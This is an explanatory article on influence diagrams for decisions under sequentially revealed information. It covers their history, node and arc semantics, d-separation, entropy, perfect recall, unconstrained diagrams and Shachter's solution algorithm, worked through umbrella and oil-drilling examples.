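# Influence diagrams and decisions under sequentially revealed information

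## What is an influence diagram, and how is it read?

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the uncertain quantities in the problem, the decision maker's choices and the value she puts on the outcomes. Arrows join the nodes, and those that point into a choice show what the decision maker knows when she chooses. The diagrams therefore suit problems in which information arrives in stages, as when a doctor orders a test, reads the result and then picks a treatment. Decision analysts use them to find the best plan in such problems. Other researchers use them to predict what a purposeful person or machine will do, or to ask whether a system has a purpose.

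### Where the diagrams came from

Influence diagrams grew out of consulting work for the American government. According to *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, by Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) first used them in 1973, on a project for the Defense Intelligence Agency. The group was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and wanted to know whether the agency's information was valuable enough to justify spending more on intelligence. An analyst named Miller invented the graphical convention, and Ronald Howard, of Stanford, coined the name. The first paper was classified. Howard and James Matheson then wrote a 1981 technical report that most people treat as the founding account. No journal published it until *Decision Analysis* reprinted it 24 years later as Howard and Matheson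 (2005), *Influence Diagrams*. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, remarks that interested readers had to hunt for copies. Horvitz dates the introduction of the diagrams to the late 1970s, but Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates it to the mid-1970s, which fits better with the 1973 project.

The SRI group needed an alternative to the decision tree, which draws every possible course of events as a separate path from root to leaf, branching at each choice and each uncertain event. For the Persian Gulf there were too many paths, according to the *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*. The number of paths multiplies with each added variable, so ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 paths, whereas an influence diagram of the same problem has ten nodes for them.

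A tree also lists events in the order in which the decision maker learns of them, so a test result comes before the condition the test is meant to detect. The tree therefore needs the probability of the condition given the test result, but experts usually know how often the test is positive when the condition is present. The analyst must first convert the experts' figures with Bayes' rule. In an influence diagram, the analyst can enter the figures as the experts give them.

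### Three kinds of node, three meanings of an arrow

An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Influence diagrams have three kinds of node.

- A chance node, usually an oval, stands for a variable outside the decision maker's direct control.
- A decision node, a rectangle, stands for a choice among listed options.
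- A utility node, often a diamond, stands for a number that measures how much the decision maker likes an outcome. Many authors call it a value node.

An arrow's meaning depends on the kind of node it enters. An arrow into a chance node represents probabilistic dependence, meaning that the probabilities of that variable may depend on the value of the variable at the arrow's tail. Arrows into a utility node represent functional dependence, meaning that the utility is a function of the variables at their tails. An arrow into a decision node is called an information arc, and it means that the decision maker knows the value of the variable at the tail when she chooses.

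The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* has a small example with all three. Someone going out must decide whether to take an umbrella. Weather and Forecast are chance nodes, with an arrow from Weather to Forecast because the forecast is a fallible sign of the weather. An information arc runs from Forecast to Umbrella, but no arrow runs from Weather to Umbrella, since the person sees only the forecast. The utility node receives arrows from Weather and Umbrella.

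An influence diagram also includes numbers that the drawing does not show. Each chance node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents (the nodes whose arrows enter it). In the textbook's example, rain has probability 0.3. The forecast is "rainy" with probability 0.6 if rain is coming and 0.1 if it is not; otherwise it is "sunny" or "cloudy". The utility node's table assigns 100 to leaving the umbrella at home on a dry day, 20 to carrying it on a dry day, 70 to having it in the rain and 0 to getting wet. The decision node starts without a table, and solving the diagram means filling one in.

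An information arc shows what the decision maker knows when she decides, but beginners tend to misread it. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, warns against reading these arcs as a list of what the decision "depends upon", or reading the diagram as a flow chart. A good umbrella decision depends on how likely rain is and how unpleasant it is to get wet, but neither has an arrow into the decision. The arc from Forecast stays in the diagram even if she would take the umbrella whatever the forecast, because she still sees the forecast.

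The ban on cycles means that a decision maker cannot learn the result of a choice before making it. Shachter discusses a patient who may have herpes encephalitis and must decide whether to take a drug with severe side effects. Knowing beforehand whether she will recover would be very useful. But recovery depends on the treatment, so the graph already has an arrow from treatment to recovery, and an information arc from recovery to treatment would create a cycle.

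### Policies and expected utility

A policy fills the empty place at a decision node. It is a rule that gives the probability of every option for each decision and each state of knowledge. "Take the umbrella if and only if the forecast is rainy" is a policy that puts all the probability on one option in each case. "Toss a coin, whatever the forecast" is a policy that divides the probability between options. Much of the literature on solving diagrams allows only the first kind. For instance, *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2013) defines a strategy as a set of functions that each return a single option for every possible past. The wider definition includes this one as a special case, and we need it to model real people, who do not always make the same choice in similar situations.

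Once a policy is in place every node has its probabilities, and the probability of a complete course of events is the product of the entries along the way. Write x for the values of all the chance variables, d for the choices, pa(·) for the parents of a node and π for the policy. Then

$$P(x,d)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid pa(x_i))\;\prod_j \pi(d_j \mid pa(d_j)).$$

The expected utility of the policy is the average utility, with each course of events weighted by this probability:

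$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{x,d} P(x,d)\,U(x,d).$$

Carrying the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy has an expected utility of 77, compared with 70 for never taking it and 35 for always taking it. Dry days have probability 0.7, and you leave the umbrella at home on nine in ten of them, so they contribute 0.7 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) = 64.4. Wet days contribute the other 0.3 × (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 0) = 12.6.

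The first of these policies requires the information arc from Forecast. Without the arc, the person has only two fixed rules to choose from, always or never (and mixtures of the two). With it, the person can choose either of two responses to each of the three forecasts, which gives eight fixed rules, including the original two.

### The oil example

The discussion from here on uses a slightly larger example. Its numbers are invented, but its form comes from Howard Raiffa's 1968 oil wildcatter problem, which Bielza and colleagues and Shachter both draw as an influence diagram.

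A landowner is deciding whether to drill for oil. Oil is present with probability 0.4. Drilling pays 100 if there is oil and loses 50 if there is none; not drilling pays 0. She can first pay 5 for a test, which comes out positive with probability 0.9 if there is oil and 0.2 if there is not. If she tests, she sees the result before deciding whether to drill. She cares only about the average amount of money she makes, so money can serve as utility.

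The diagram has two chance nodes (Oil and Result), two decision nodes (Test and Drill) and two utility nodes (Test cost and Drilling payoff). The values of the utility nodes add up to the total utility. Seven arrows connect the six nodes.

Two arrows enter Result. One comes from Oil, because the presence of oil makes a positive result more likely. The other comes from Test, because without a test there is no result to see. Together they fix the shape of the probability table for Result:

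| Result | No test | Test, oil present | Test, no oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Negative | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two more arrows enter Drill, from Result and from Test. These are information arcs, which show that the owner knows whether she ordered the test and what it showed when she decides whether to drill. Many authors would leave out the arrow from Test because they assume perfect recall, meaning that a decision maker remembers her earlier choices and observations. The last three arrows enter the utility nodes. Test cost depends only on Test, and Drilling payoff depends on Drill and Oil.

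The missing arrows matter just as much. No arrow enters Oil, so neither decision can change what is in the ground. No arrow enters Test, so the owner makes her first choice with no observation to guide her. No arrow runs from Oil to Drill, so she doesn't find out whether the oil is there before she decides whether to drill. She can learn only a test result, and whether that result exists depends on her earlier choice, a pattern known as feedback.

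A decision tree for the same example would need probabilities that the problem description does not give. On the branch where the owner tests, the test result comes first and the oil last, so the tree needs the probability of a positive result, which is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the probability of oil given that result, which is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. It also needs the probability of oil after a negative result, which is 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08. Solving the influence diagram requires these figures too, but the person who builds it does not have to calculate them, which saves a lot of trouble in a large problem.

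The table for Result includes a dummy value, "None", for when no test is done. A tree would omit the result on that branch, but an influence diagram has one node per variable, and that node must have a value in every course of events. Influence diagrams are therefore a poor fit for asymmetric problems, in which some events or options exist only on some paths. Bielza and colleagues give the example of an electricity company deciding what kind of nuclear reactor to build. The tree has 21 paths, while the standard influence diagram, with its dummy values, expands to 144. Trees therefore keep an advantage in small asymmetric problems, and several later variants of the influence diagram exist mainly to remove that advantage.

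### Reading independence off the graph: d-separation

A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow that is present, because it means some independence must hold whatever the probabilities are. As Shachter explains, an arrow between chance nodes only allows for dependence, and the probabilities may still make the nodes independent. He imagines a contest in which a player spins two fair coins and wins a prize if they match. Both coins have arrows to the prize, but knowing how one coin landed doesn't change the chance of winning, which is still one half.

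The early influence diagrams had no formal account of which independences follow from a given graph. The retrospective *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* lists this as one reason they had only a mild effect on research in automated reasoning. The missing account, called d-separation, came from work on Bayesian networks, which are in effect influence diagrams with only chance nodes. It tests the graph to determine whether two sets of variables must be independent given a third. The test looks at the paths between the two sets, which may follow arrows in either direction, and the result depends on the nodes in the middle of each path, where the arrows can be arranged in only three ways.

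In a **chain**, A → B → C, observing the middle node blocks the path between A and C. Shachter's example is the price of a stock yesterday, today and tomorrow, in a model where each day's price depends only on the previous day's. Yesterday's price helps predict tomorrow's only if today's is unknown.

**Fork**, A ← B → C. Two companies bid for an oil lease, and each bases its bid on its own estimate of what the lease is worth. The bids tend to be high together because both depend on the true value. Assuming no collusion, anyone who knew that value would learn nothing more about one bid from the other. Here too, observing the middle node blocks the path. Shachter recounts that the accepted model of bidding, from 1956, wrongly treated rivals' bids as irrelevant to the value of the contract once a company's own bid was known. Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the mistake in 1971, after oil companies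 had overpaid by many millions for leases on the Gulf Coast. The old model did not account for the fact that winning an auction is evidence of having bid too much.

In a **collider**, A → B ← C, observation has the opposite effect, since observing B opens a path that is otherwise blocked. For example, a visitor at a friend's house may sneeze because of a cold or a cat allergy. Before she sneezes, the two causes are unrelated. If she sneezes and then notices scratches on the furniture, which suggest a cat, a cold becomes less likely because an allergy could explain the sneeze. Observing something further downstream, such as a friend's report that she sneezed, also opens the path.

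Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, combine the three cases into one test. A set L of observed variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in L, or a collider that is not in L and has no descendants in L. If L blocks every path between two sets of variables, it d-separates them. By one theorem, variables that L d-separates are independent given L under every assignment of probabilities that fits the graph. By a second, if L does not d-separate them, at least one such assignment makes them dependent given L, so the arrows alone imply no further independences. The test takes time proportional to the number of arrows.

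Once a policy is fixed, the d-separation test also applies to influence diagrams. In the oil example, Oil and Test are independent when nothing is observed, because every path between them contains a collider, at Result, Drill or Drilling payoff. The owner's ordering a test is therefore no evidence of oil. Given Test and Result, all paths between Oil and Drill are blocked as well. The path from Oil through Result to Drill is a chain whose middle node is observed. The path through Result and then Test is open at Result, an observed collider, but blocked at Test, the observed middle node of a fork. The path through Drilling payoff is blocked by an unobserved collider. Drill is therefore independent of Oil given Test and Result, which means that under any policy the owner's choice can depend on the oil only through what she has observed.

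### Measuring uncertainty: entropy

D-separation settles whether one variable can carry information about another. It does not measure how much. For that the standard tool is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication. The entropy of a variable X is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x).$$

The quantity −ln P(x) measures the surprise at learning that X has the value x. It is large for improbable values and zero for certain ones, and entropy is its average. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the most that any variable with two values can have. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and a coin with two heads has zero. The presence of oil, at a probability of 0.4, has an entropy of 0.67 nats, so it is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

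Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who learns Y:

$$H(X\mid Y)=\sum_y P(y)\,H(X\mid Y=y).$$

The owner's test has a 0.48 probability of a positive result, which raises the probability of oil to 0.75 and lowers the entropy to 0.56 nats. It has a 0.52 probability of a negative result, which lowers the entropy to 0.27 nats. Weighted by these probabilities, the average entropy after the test is 0.41 nats, about 0.26 less than the original 0.67.

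On average, an observation never increases uncertainty, but a particular result can. If the probability of oil had been only 0.1, a positive result would have raised it to one third and increased the entropy from 0.33 to 0.64 nats. The owner would have started out fairly sure the field was dry and become much less sure.

Entropy measures uncertainty about choices as well as about oil. Suppose an owner always tests and drills exactly when the result is positive. A neighbour who knows this rule but never sees the results gives her a 0.48 probability of drilling. Her choice then has an entropy of 0.69 nats, about the same as a coin toss. A neighbour who also sees each result before the owner acts can predict her choice with certainty, so its conditional entropy given the result is zero.

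## How does a diagram record what is learned between one decision and the next?

In the oil example, the landowner learns something once between her two decisions, when the test result comes in. Longer problems have many such moments. The information arcs in an influence diagram have to show when these moments occur, because the diagram has no timeline.

### Sorting the variables by when they come to light

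Suppose a problem has n decisions, D₁ to Dₙ, taken in that order. Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (2013), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, sort its chance variables into n + 1 sets. The first set, I₀, holds what the decision maker knows before her first decision. Each set Iₖ in the middle holds what she learns after decision Dₖ and before the next one. The last set, Iₙ, holds whatever she learns too late to use, or never learns at all. Together they put the whole problem in order:

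$$I_0 \prec D_1 \prec I_1 \prec D_2 \prec \cdots \prec D_n \prec I_n.$$

A variable's set depends on the earliest decision that one of its information arcs enters. If that decision is D₁, the variable belongs to I₀, and if it is D₂, the variable belongs to I₁. A variable with no information arcs belongs to Iₙ. In the oil example, I₀ is empty, I₁ contains Result and I₂ contains Oil. Oil comes last, even though its value was fixed long before the test, because variables are ordered by when the owner learns their values.

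Some of the sets may be empty. In Jensen and colleagues' four-decision example, the decision maker knows one variable at the start, learns two after her first decision, none after her second and one after her third, and does not learn the other eight before her last decision. The order in which she learns the variables within a set makes no difference, because no decision falls between them. Bielza and colleagues mention a doctor who admits a patient to hospital and later learns the cost of the stay and whether the patient caught an infection there. These two discoveries can come in either order if the doctor makes no decision between them.

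Adding a single arc can make a variable known several decisions earlier. *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013) gives an example with three decisions and a variable B that stays hidden until all three have been made. Adding an arc from B to the first decision moves B from the last set to the first, so the decision maker knows B's value for all three decisions.

Jensen and colleagues impose one restriction on the order, which is that a decision cannot affect anything the decision maker has already observed. In symbols,

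$$P(I_k \mid I_0,\dots,I_{k-1},D_1,\dots,D_n)=P(I_k \mid I_0,\dots,I_{k-1},D_1,\dots,D_k).$$

The left side conditions on every decision, including later ones, and the right side only on the decisions up to Dₖ. The two are equal because later decisions do not affect what the decision maker sees now. The ban on cycles already guarantees this, for the same reason that the encephalitis patient cannot know, when she chooses her treatment, whether she will recover.

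### One path, and perfect recall

All this assumes that the decisions have a fixed order. A standard influence diagram must therefore contain a path along the arrows that passes through every decision node. Because the graph has no cycles, all such paths visit the decisions in the same order. In the oil example, the path is Test → Result → Drill.

It also presupposes perfect recall. As Shachter defines this condition, the parents of each decision are the parents of the previous decision, the previous decision itself, and whatever has come to light since:

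$$pa(D_{k+1}) = pa(D_k)\cup\{D_k\}\cup I_k.$$

*Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012) treats a diagram as inconsistent, and therefore invalid, if a rational individual forgets by one decision something they knew at the previous one. A valid diagram must have at least one order of the decisions in which nothing is forgotten.

Perfect recall adds many arcs to a diagram. *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks* (Zhang, 1994) describes a ski shop whose owner checks his stock on the first of each month, from September to February, and decides how much to order from the wholesaler. Six information arcs, one from each month's stock to that month's order, show what he newly learns before each decision. He also remembers every earlier stock and every earlier order, which adds 30 more arcs. Most authors omit these because they would make the diagram hard to read, and anyone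 who knows that the owner has perfect recall can infer them.

The convention can mislead a reader, because a missing arrow into a decision may be shorthand. If the oil diagram had no arrow from Test to Drill, a reader couldn't tell from the drawing alone whether its author was assuming perfect recall.

Perfect recall also makes policies enormous, because a policy must cover every possible past. Zhang cites Provan and Clarke's model of acute abdominal pain, in which each decision has six parents from its own point in time. With ten points in time, the last decision has 69 parents: 60 observations and nine earlier decisions. If each parent has only two values, the policy for that decision needs 2⁶⁹ entries, or about 6 × 10²⁰. If the doctor ignores everything before the previous time point, the policy needs only 2¹³ entries, or 8,192, but the model no longer has perfect recall.

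### Feedback without a cycle

A doctor sets a dose, the dose changes the patient's blood pressure, and the doctor reads the pressure and sets the dose again. Drawing this feedback with one node for the dose and one for the pressure would create a cycle, which an influence diagram does not allow.

A diagram can avoid loops by giving a variable a new node each time it takes a value. Shachter does this for prices and quantities in a market, where a price influences a later quantity, which influences a still later price, so no arrow points backwards in time. The doctor's loop becomes First dose → Pressure → Second dose → Later pressure, and so on. Two arrows together represent the feedback. The one from the first dose to the pressure represents probabilistic dependence, and the one from the pressure to the second dose is an information arc.

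The oil example contains one such pair, Test → Result → Drill. If the owner decides not to test, Result is certain to be "None" and the probability of oil stays at 0.4. Her best choice is then to drill, with an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10. If she tests and drills only after a positive result, her expected payoff is 0.36 × 100 − 0.12 × 50 − 5 = 25, where 0.36 is the probability that oil is present and the result is positive, and 0.12 is the probability that oil is absent and the result is positive.

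If the information arc from Result to Drill is deleted and nothing else changes, Result moves from I₁ to I₂. The test still costs 5 and is as accurate as before, but the owner no longer sees the result before she decides whether to drill. Her best plan after testing is to drill regardless, which yields an expected 10 minus the cost of the test, or 5. The test, which raised her expected earnings from 10 to 25 when the arc was present, now lowers them from 10 to 5.

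The arrow from Test to Result is also needed, for a different reason. It shows that what the owner learns depends on her decision to test. If the government surveyed every field at its own expense and published the findings, she would still learn something before drilling. But there would be no feedback, because she would learn it whatever she had done, much as the person with the umbrella hears the forecast.

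### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a standard model of someone who controls a process over many periods. Each period has a state, an action and a reward. The next state depends on chance and on the present state and action, but not on anything earlier. The influence diagram is a chain of chance nodes for the states, with a decision node and a utility node for each period. An information arc runs from each state to the action of the same period. Arrows run from the state and the action to both the next state and the reward. In Shachter's version, an arrow also runs from the next state to the reward.

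Zhang takes the ski shop example from the literature on these processes. The state is the stock, the action is the order, and the reward is the month's profit. When the owner places his December order, he knows the December stock and, by perfect recall, all the stocks and orders since September. He can ignore the older figures because, given December's stock and order, January's stock is independent of everything that came before. The same holds in each month up to the last, and there is always a best plan in which each order depends only on the current stock.

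This result also requires that the rewards add up. Zhang points out that the older convention of one utility node for the whole problem hides this additivity, because every stock and every order then has an arrow into the same node, and the current state no longer separates the future from the past. In some problems the rewards don't add up. For example, the owner may care only about whether the season's profit reaches some target, because otherwise the bank will close the shop. In December he then needs to know how much he has already earned as well as his current stock.

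In a partially observable Markov decision process, the decision maker sees only an imperfect sign of the state. Each state has an arrow to an observation, and an information arc runs from that observation to the action. Bielza and colleagues describe such a problem, originally from Lauritzen and Nilsson, about a pig breeder. In each of three months he tests a pig for a disease and decides whether to inject it with a drug. In the fourth month he sells it at a price that depends on its health. The first test result is in I₀, since he has it before his first decision. The second and third arrive between decisions. The pig's true health in all four months belongs to the last set.

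When the breeder makes his third decision, he knows three test results and two earlier choices, and unlike the shop owner, he can use all of them. If the latest test is negative but the first two were positive, the pig is more likely to be ill than if all three were negative, because tests can be wrong and illness tends to last. The d-separation test also shows that the first result is still relevant, because the path from it back to the pig's health in the first month and forward to its health in the fourth has no observed node in the middle and so is not blocked. With two possible results for each test and two options for each injection, there are 2⁵ = 32 states of knowledge at the third decision, and the breeder's policy must specify a choice for each.

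### Turning a diagram into a decision tree

Howard and Matheson solved influence diagrams by first converting them into decision trees. According to Zhang, they could do this only for diagrams with a path through all the decisions and with perfect recall, which helps explain why later authors kept both requirements for so long. A decision tree requires both because each branch is a complete history, and a decision maker at any point on it knows every choice and event that led there.

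A tree follows the order in which the decision maker learns things. If every chance node can come after its parents in that order, the diagram's tables fit into the tree unchanged. The ski shop meets this condition. Its tree begins with September's stock, then September's order, then October's stock, and the table for October's stock is conditional on exactly the first two.

If a hidden variable has an arrow, directly or through other nodes, to something the decision maker observes, as Oil has to Result and the pig's health has to its test results, the analyst must reverse such arrows with Bayes' rule before drawing the tree. The oil diagram without the arrow from Result to Drill needs no reversal, because the owner learns nothing before she drills and the tree can therefore place Oil ahead of Result.

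Shachter calls the operation arc reversal. Reversing an arrow from A to B begins with multiplying the two tables to get the joint probabilities of A and B. Summing these over the values of A gives a new table for B without A among its parents. Dividing the joint probabilities by this new table gives the probability of A given B. Each node also inherits the other's parents. The reversal is allowed only if no other route along the arrows leads from A to B, since otherwise the reversed arrow would complete a cycle.

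In the oil example, the new tables contain the figures already calculated for the decision tree. Oil also inherits an arrow from Test, but this arrow is redundant because the result already shows whether a test was done.

An inherited arrow can represent a real dependence, though, even if it may look strange. Shachter's example is a blood test for HIV. In the original diagram, both the infection and the type of test have arrows to the result, and no arrow connects the type of test to the infection. Reversing the arrow between infection and result adds an arrow from the type of test to the infection, because how much a positive result proves depends on how reliable the test was. The reversed diagram gives the right probabilities, but the new arrow is not causal, since the choice of test does not affect whether the patient is infected.

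### When the order is itself a choice

The path through all the decisions requires the analyst to fix their order in advance. Nielsen and Jensen object that this is often unnecessary, because a decision maker who learns nothing between two decisions can make them in either order. They propose partial influence diagrams, which leave the order open in such cases, and give rules for checking that the order doesn't affect the best plan.

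In other problems the order does matter, and the best order depends on what is learned along the way. Bielza and colleagues describe a physician who suspects diabetes and can order a blood test or a cheaper urine test, look at the result, and then decide whether to order another. A standard influence diagram can represent this with two decision nodes, First test and Second test, each with three options (blood, urine or none). Each decision has a result node with five values, since either test can show raised or normal glucose and there may be no test. This is manageable for two tests, but Bielza and colleagues consider it hopeless for twenty.

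Jensen and Vomlelová's *Unconstrained Influence Diagrams* (2013, first presented in 2002) drops the path through all the decisions. The physician's diagram then has one decision node for the blood test and one for the urine test, and it does not indicate which comes first. A double circle marks each chance variable that she can observe, and she observes it as soon as she has made every decision that leads to it along the arrows. She therefore sees the blood result after the decision about the blood test, whenever she makes it. Only the treatment decision has a fixed place, after both tests. A quantity that she can measure both before and after a decision needs two nodes, as in any unrolled process.

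A plan for such a diagram must do what an ordinary policy does and also pick the next step, given everything known so far. For instance, the physician might start with the urine test and order the blood test only if the urine test is positive.

In Jensen and Vomlelová's example, a king must set his daughter's suitor three tasks. One is to kill either a unicorn or a dragon, another is to spend a night in the royal tomb or the haunted tower, and the third is to swim the river or climb the highest mountain. The king may retire or start a war whenever he likes, but he can't start a war after he retires, and the wedding must wait until he has set all three tasks. How the suitor does in one task may affect which task the king should set next.

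To solve the king's problem, a computer has to compare different orders of the steps, but it can skip some of them. Waiting to look at a free observation never helps, so the decision maker can always look at once. Two decisions in a row, with no observation between them, can swap places, so the computer needs to try only one order. Different orders of the same steps lead to the same knowledge, so the computer can merge them. Ten tests can come in 3,628,800 orders, but there are only 1,024 sets of tests that the physician might already have dealt with.

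Even so, each additional decision roughly quadruples the storage needed. With n decisions in no fixed order, the program searches a structure of about 2ⁿ nodes, each with a table of about 2ⁿ entries. Jensen and Vomlelová's program solved the king's problem in 30 seconds, but it took 8 minutes in the worst case with nine decisions and ran out of memory with ten. It ran on the computers of 2002, but faster machines raise the limit by only a few decisions. Luque, Nielsen and Jensen later developed a method that the user can stop at any time and still get a usable plan (Witte, Lucchese and Vinkhuijzen, 2015, *Influence Diagrams, their Evaluation and their Applications*).

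### When an option removes a later question

Asymmetric problems are also hard to represent in the notation. Bielza and colleagues find three sorts of asymmetry in the example of the electricity company and its reactor. If the company builds an advanced reactor, the question of whether a conventional one would have worked does not arise. If tests of the advanced design go badly, the regulator will refuse a licence and the company cannot build it. The company sees a test result before building only if it ordered the test.

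A standard influence diagram represents a problem as if every question always arose and every option were always open. When a test result is missing, the analyst adds a dummy value, as in the oil example. When an option is forbidden, she adds a huge penalty to the utility so that no best plan includes it. The dummy value is a nuisance if the variable has arrows to other chance nodes, because she must then make up probabilities for those nodes for the case with no result.

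Sequential influence diagrams solve this problem, which remains in unconstrained influence diagrams because their test results still need a value for "no test". Separate arrows show the order of events, and the analyst can attach conditions to them, so that the blood glucose reading follows the blood test decision only if the physician ordered the test. A box around the two tests shows that their order is open. Bielza and colleagues judge sequential influence diagrams the most efficient notation for problems with many tests in no fixed order, though finding the exact best plan for such problems may still take too long. They also note that some cases remain hard to draw in any notation, such as a risky treatment that a patient may receive at most twice, with a control treatment before and after each time.

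## How is the best plan found, and what is an observation worth?

The best plan is the policy with the highest expected utility, and in a small problem an analyst can find it by trying every policy. The landowner has only 16 plans that fix one option for each situation, because she chooses whether to test and whether to drill in each of three situations (after a positive result, after a negative result and without a test). The pig breeder has two states of knowledge at his first decision, eight at his second and 32 at his third, with two options in each, so he has 2⁴² plans, or more than four trillion. If he works backwards from the last decision, he needs only 42 comparisons.

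### Working backwards

At the last decision no choices remain, so the decision maker only has to average over what she still does not know. For each option she computes the expected utility given everything she has seen and done, and she takes the best. In the notation of Jensen and colleagues, with U for the total utility,

$$\rho_n=\max_{D_n}\sum_{I_n}P(I_n\mid I_0,\dots,I_{n-1},D_1,\dots,D_n)\,U.$$

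The result, ρₙ, is a table with one number for each possible past. It gives the value of arriving at the last decision with that past and then choosing well. At the decision before, this table takes the place of the utility, and the same holds at every earlier step:

$$\rho_k=\max_{D_k}\sum_{I_k}P(I_k\mid I_0,\dots,I_{k-1},D_1,\dots,D_k)\,\rho_{k+1}.$$

The probabilities in this formula mention no decision later than Dₖ. That is why Jensen and colleagues had to rule out decisions that affect earlier observations: otherwise the decision maker could not work out the odds of what she is about to see without first knowing what she will do afterwards. A last average, over what she knows at the start, gives the expected utility of the best plan. Written out in full, the recursion is a single chain of alternating sums and maxima:

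$$\sum_{I_0}\max_{D_1}\sum_{I_1}\max_{D_2}\cdots\max_{D_n}\sum_{I_n}P(I_0,\dots,I_n\mid D_1,\dots,D_n)\,U.$$

(Models of people who do not always pick the best option replace the maximum with something softer.)

In the oil example the last decision is whether to drill, and the owner can face it in three situations.

| What the owner knows | Probability of oil | Expected payoff of drilling | Best choice | Value of the situation |
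|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 0.75 | 62.5 | Drill | 62.5 |
| Negative result | 0.08 | −38.5 | Do not drill | 0 |
| No test done | 0.40 | 10 | Drill | 10 |

The payoff after a positive result, for example, is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 50. The owner can then use the last column to decide whether to test. A positive result has probability 0.48, so testing is worth 0.48 × 62.5 + 0.52 × 0 = 30 before subtracting its cost and 25 after. Not testing is worth 10, so the best plan is to order the test and drill only if the result is positive. Two of the 16 plans do this, and they differ only in what the owner would have done without a test.

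### Why the sums and maxima must stay in order

A sum and a maximum that stand next to each other do not in general give the same answer when they change places. For one variable and one decision,

$$\sum_x \max_d P(x)\,U(x,d)\;\ge\;\max_d\sum_x P(x)\,U(x,d).$$

The left side describes a decision maker who sees x before choosing, so she can pick a different option for each value of x, while the right side describes one who does not see x and must pick one option for all values.

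If an analyst solving the oil example moved the maximum over Drill outside the sum over Result, the owner would have to decide whether to drill before the result came in, as if the information arc from Result to Drill were missing. Testing would then be worth only 5 after its cost. If the analyst instead moved the sum over Oil outside the maximum over Drill, the owner would drill exactly where there was oil. That plan would bring in 40 before the cost of the test, but she cannot carry it out because she does not know where the oil is.

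Swapping two adjacent sums, or two adjacent maxima, does not change the result. So the order of two observations does not matter if no decision is made between them, and the order of two decisions does not matter if nothing is observed between them.

### Shachter's algorithm

For some years analysts ran this recursion on decision trees, as Howard and Matheson had done. In *A New Method for Influence Diagram Evaluation*, Qi and Poole (1993) trace the idea of solving the diagram directly to Olmsted's 1983 work and credit Shachter with the first complete algorithm, published in 1986 in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*. The algorithm shrinks the diagram one node at a time without changing the expected utility of the best plan. At the end, a single utility node remains, containing that expected utility.

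The simplest step is to delete barren nodes. A chance or decision node is barren if it has no children, which means nothing depends on it. In the version of the oil diagram without the arrow from Result to Drill, Result has no children, so it can be deleted along with the arrows into it. Test then affects only what the owner pays and what she remembers, and the memory is of no use to her, so she clearly should not order a test.

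A chance node can also go if its only child is a utility node. The algorithm averages over it. If X is the chance node and V the table of the utility node, the new table is

$$V_{\text{new}}(a,b,c)=\sum_x P(x\mid a,b)\,V_{\text{old}}(x,b,c).$$

Here a stands for the values of the parents of X only, b for the values of the parents that X and the utility node share, and c for the values of the parents of the utility node only. X's parents become parents of the utility node, because the average depends on them.

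For a decision node, the algorithm maximizes. The utility node must be its only child, and every other parent of the utility node must be something the decision maker knows when she chooses. Then

$$V_{\text{new}}(b)=\max_d V_{\text{old}}(d,b),$$

and the algorithm writes down which option achieves the maximum for each b. Those notes are the best policy. The condition on the parents keeps sums and maxima in their proper order. If a hidden variable were still among the parents, the maximization would pick an option for each of its values, as though the decision maker could see it.

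Often the diagram meets none of these conditions, and the algorithm must first reverse an arrow with Bayes' rule, as an analyst does before drawing a tree. The oil diagram needs such a reversal. The algorithm cannot average over Oil, because Oil has two children, and it cannot remove Drill while the drilling payoff depends on Oil. The algorithm solves the diagram as follows.

1. Reverse the arrow from Oil to Result. The table for Result now gives a positive test a probability of 0.48, and the table for Oil gives the probability of oil after each result.
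2. Remove Oil, whose only child is now the drilling payoff. The payoff of drilling becomes 62.5 after a positive result, −38.5 after a negative one and 10 without a test.
3. Remove Drill by taking the better option in each case, which leaves 62.5, 0 and 10. Write down "drill, do not drill, drill".
4. Remove Result by averaging. The payoff is now 30 if the owner tests and 10 if she does not.
5. Add the two utility nodes together, which gives 25 and 10, and remove Test. Write down "test". The remaining utility node contains the number 25.

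Shachter's original algorithm allowed only one utility node. In 1990, he and Tatman added a step that merges utility nodes. According to *A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation* (Hansen, Shi and Khaled, 2016), it is best to delay merging as long as possible, because a merged table has the parents of both nodes and so is larger than either node's own table.

Qi and Poole point out that in asymmetric problems, methods that work directly on the diagram still fill in table entries for combinations that cannot happen, such as a positive result without a test. They therefore went back to solving problems in two phases, but translated the diagram into a compact graph that leaves out impossible combinations, instead of the full tree that Howard and Matheson had used.

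### Why large diagrams are expensive to solve

Shachter's algorithm often avoids much of the growth that makes decision trees large, because each step uses only the tables that include the node in question. But under perfect recall its policy still needs an entry for every possible past, and the number of pasts multiplies with each stage. Hansen and colleagues discuss a robot that has ten moves to find its way out of a maze. Before each move its sensors give one of 16 readings, and it can then go in any of four directions. That makes 64 combinations per stage and 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible histories over the ten stages, which is too many for any computer to write down in a table.

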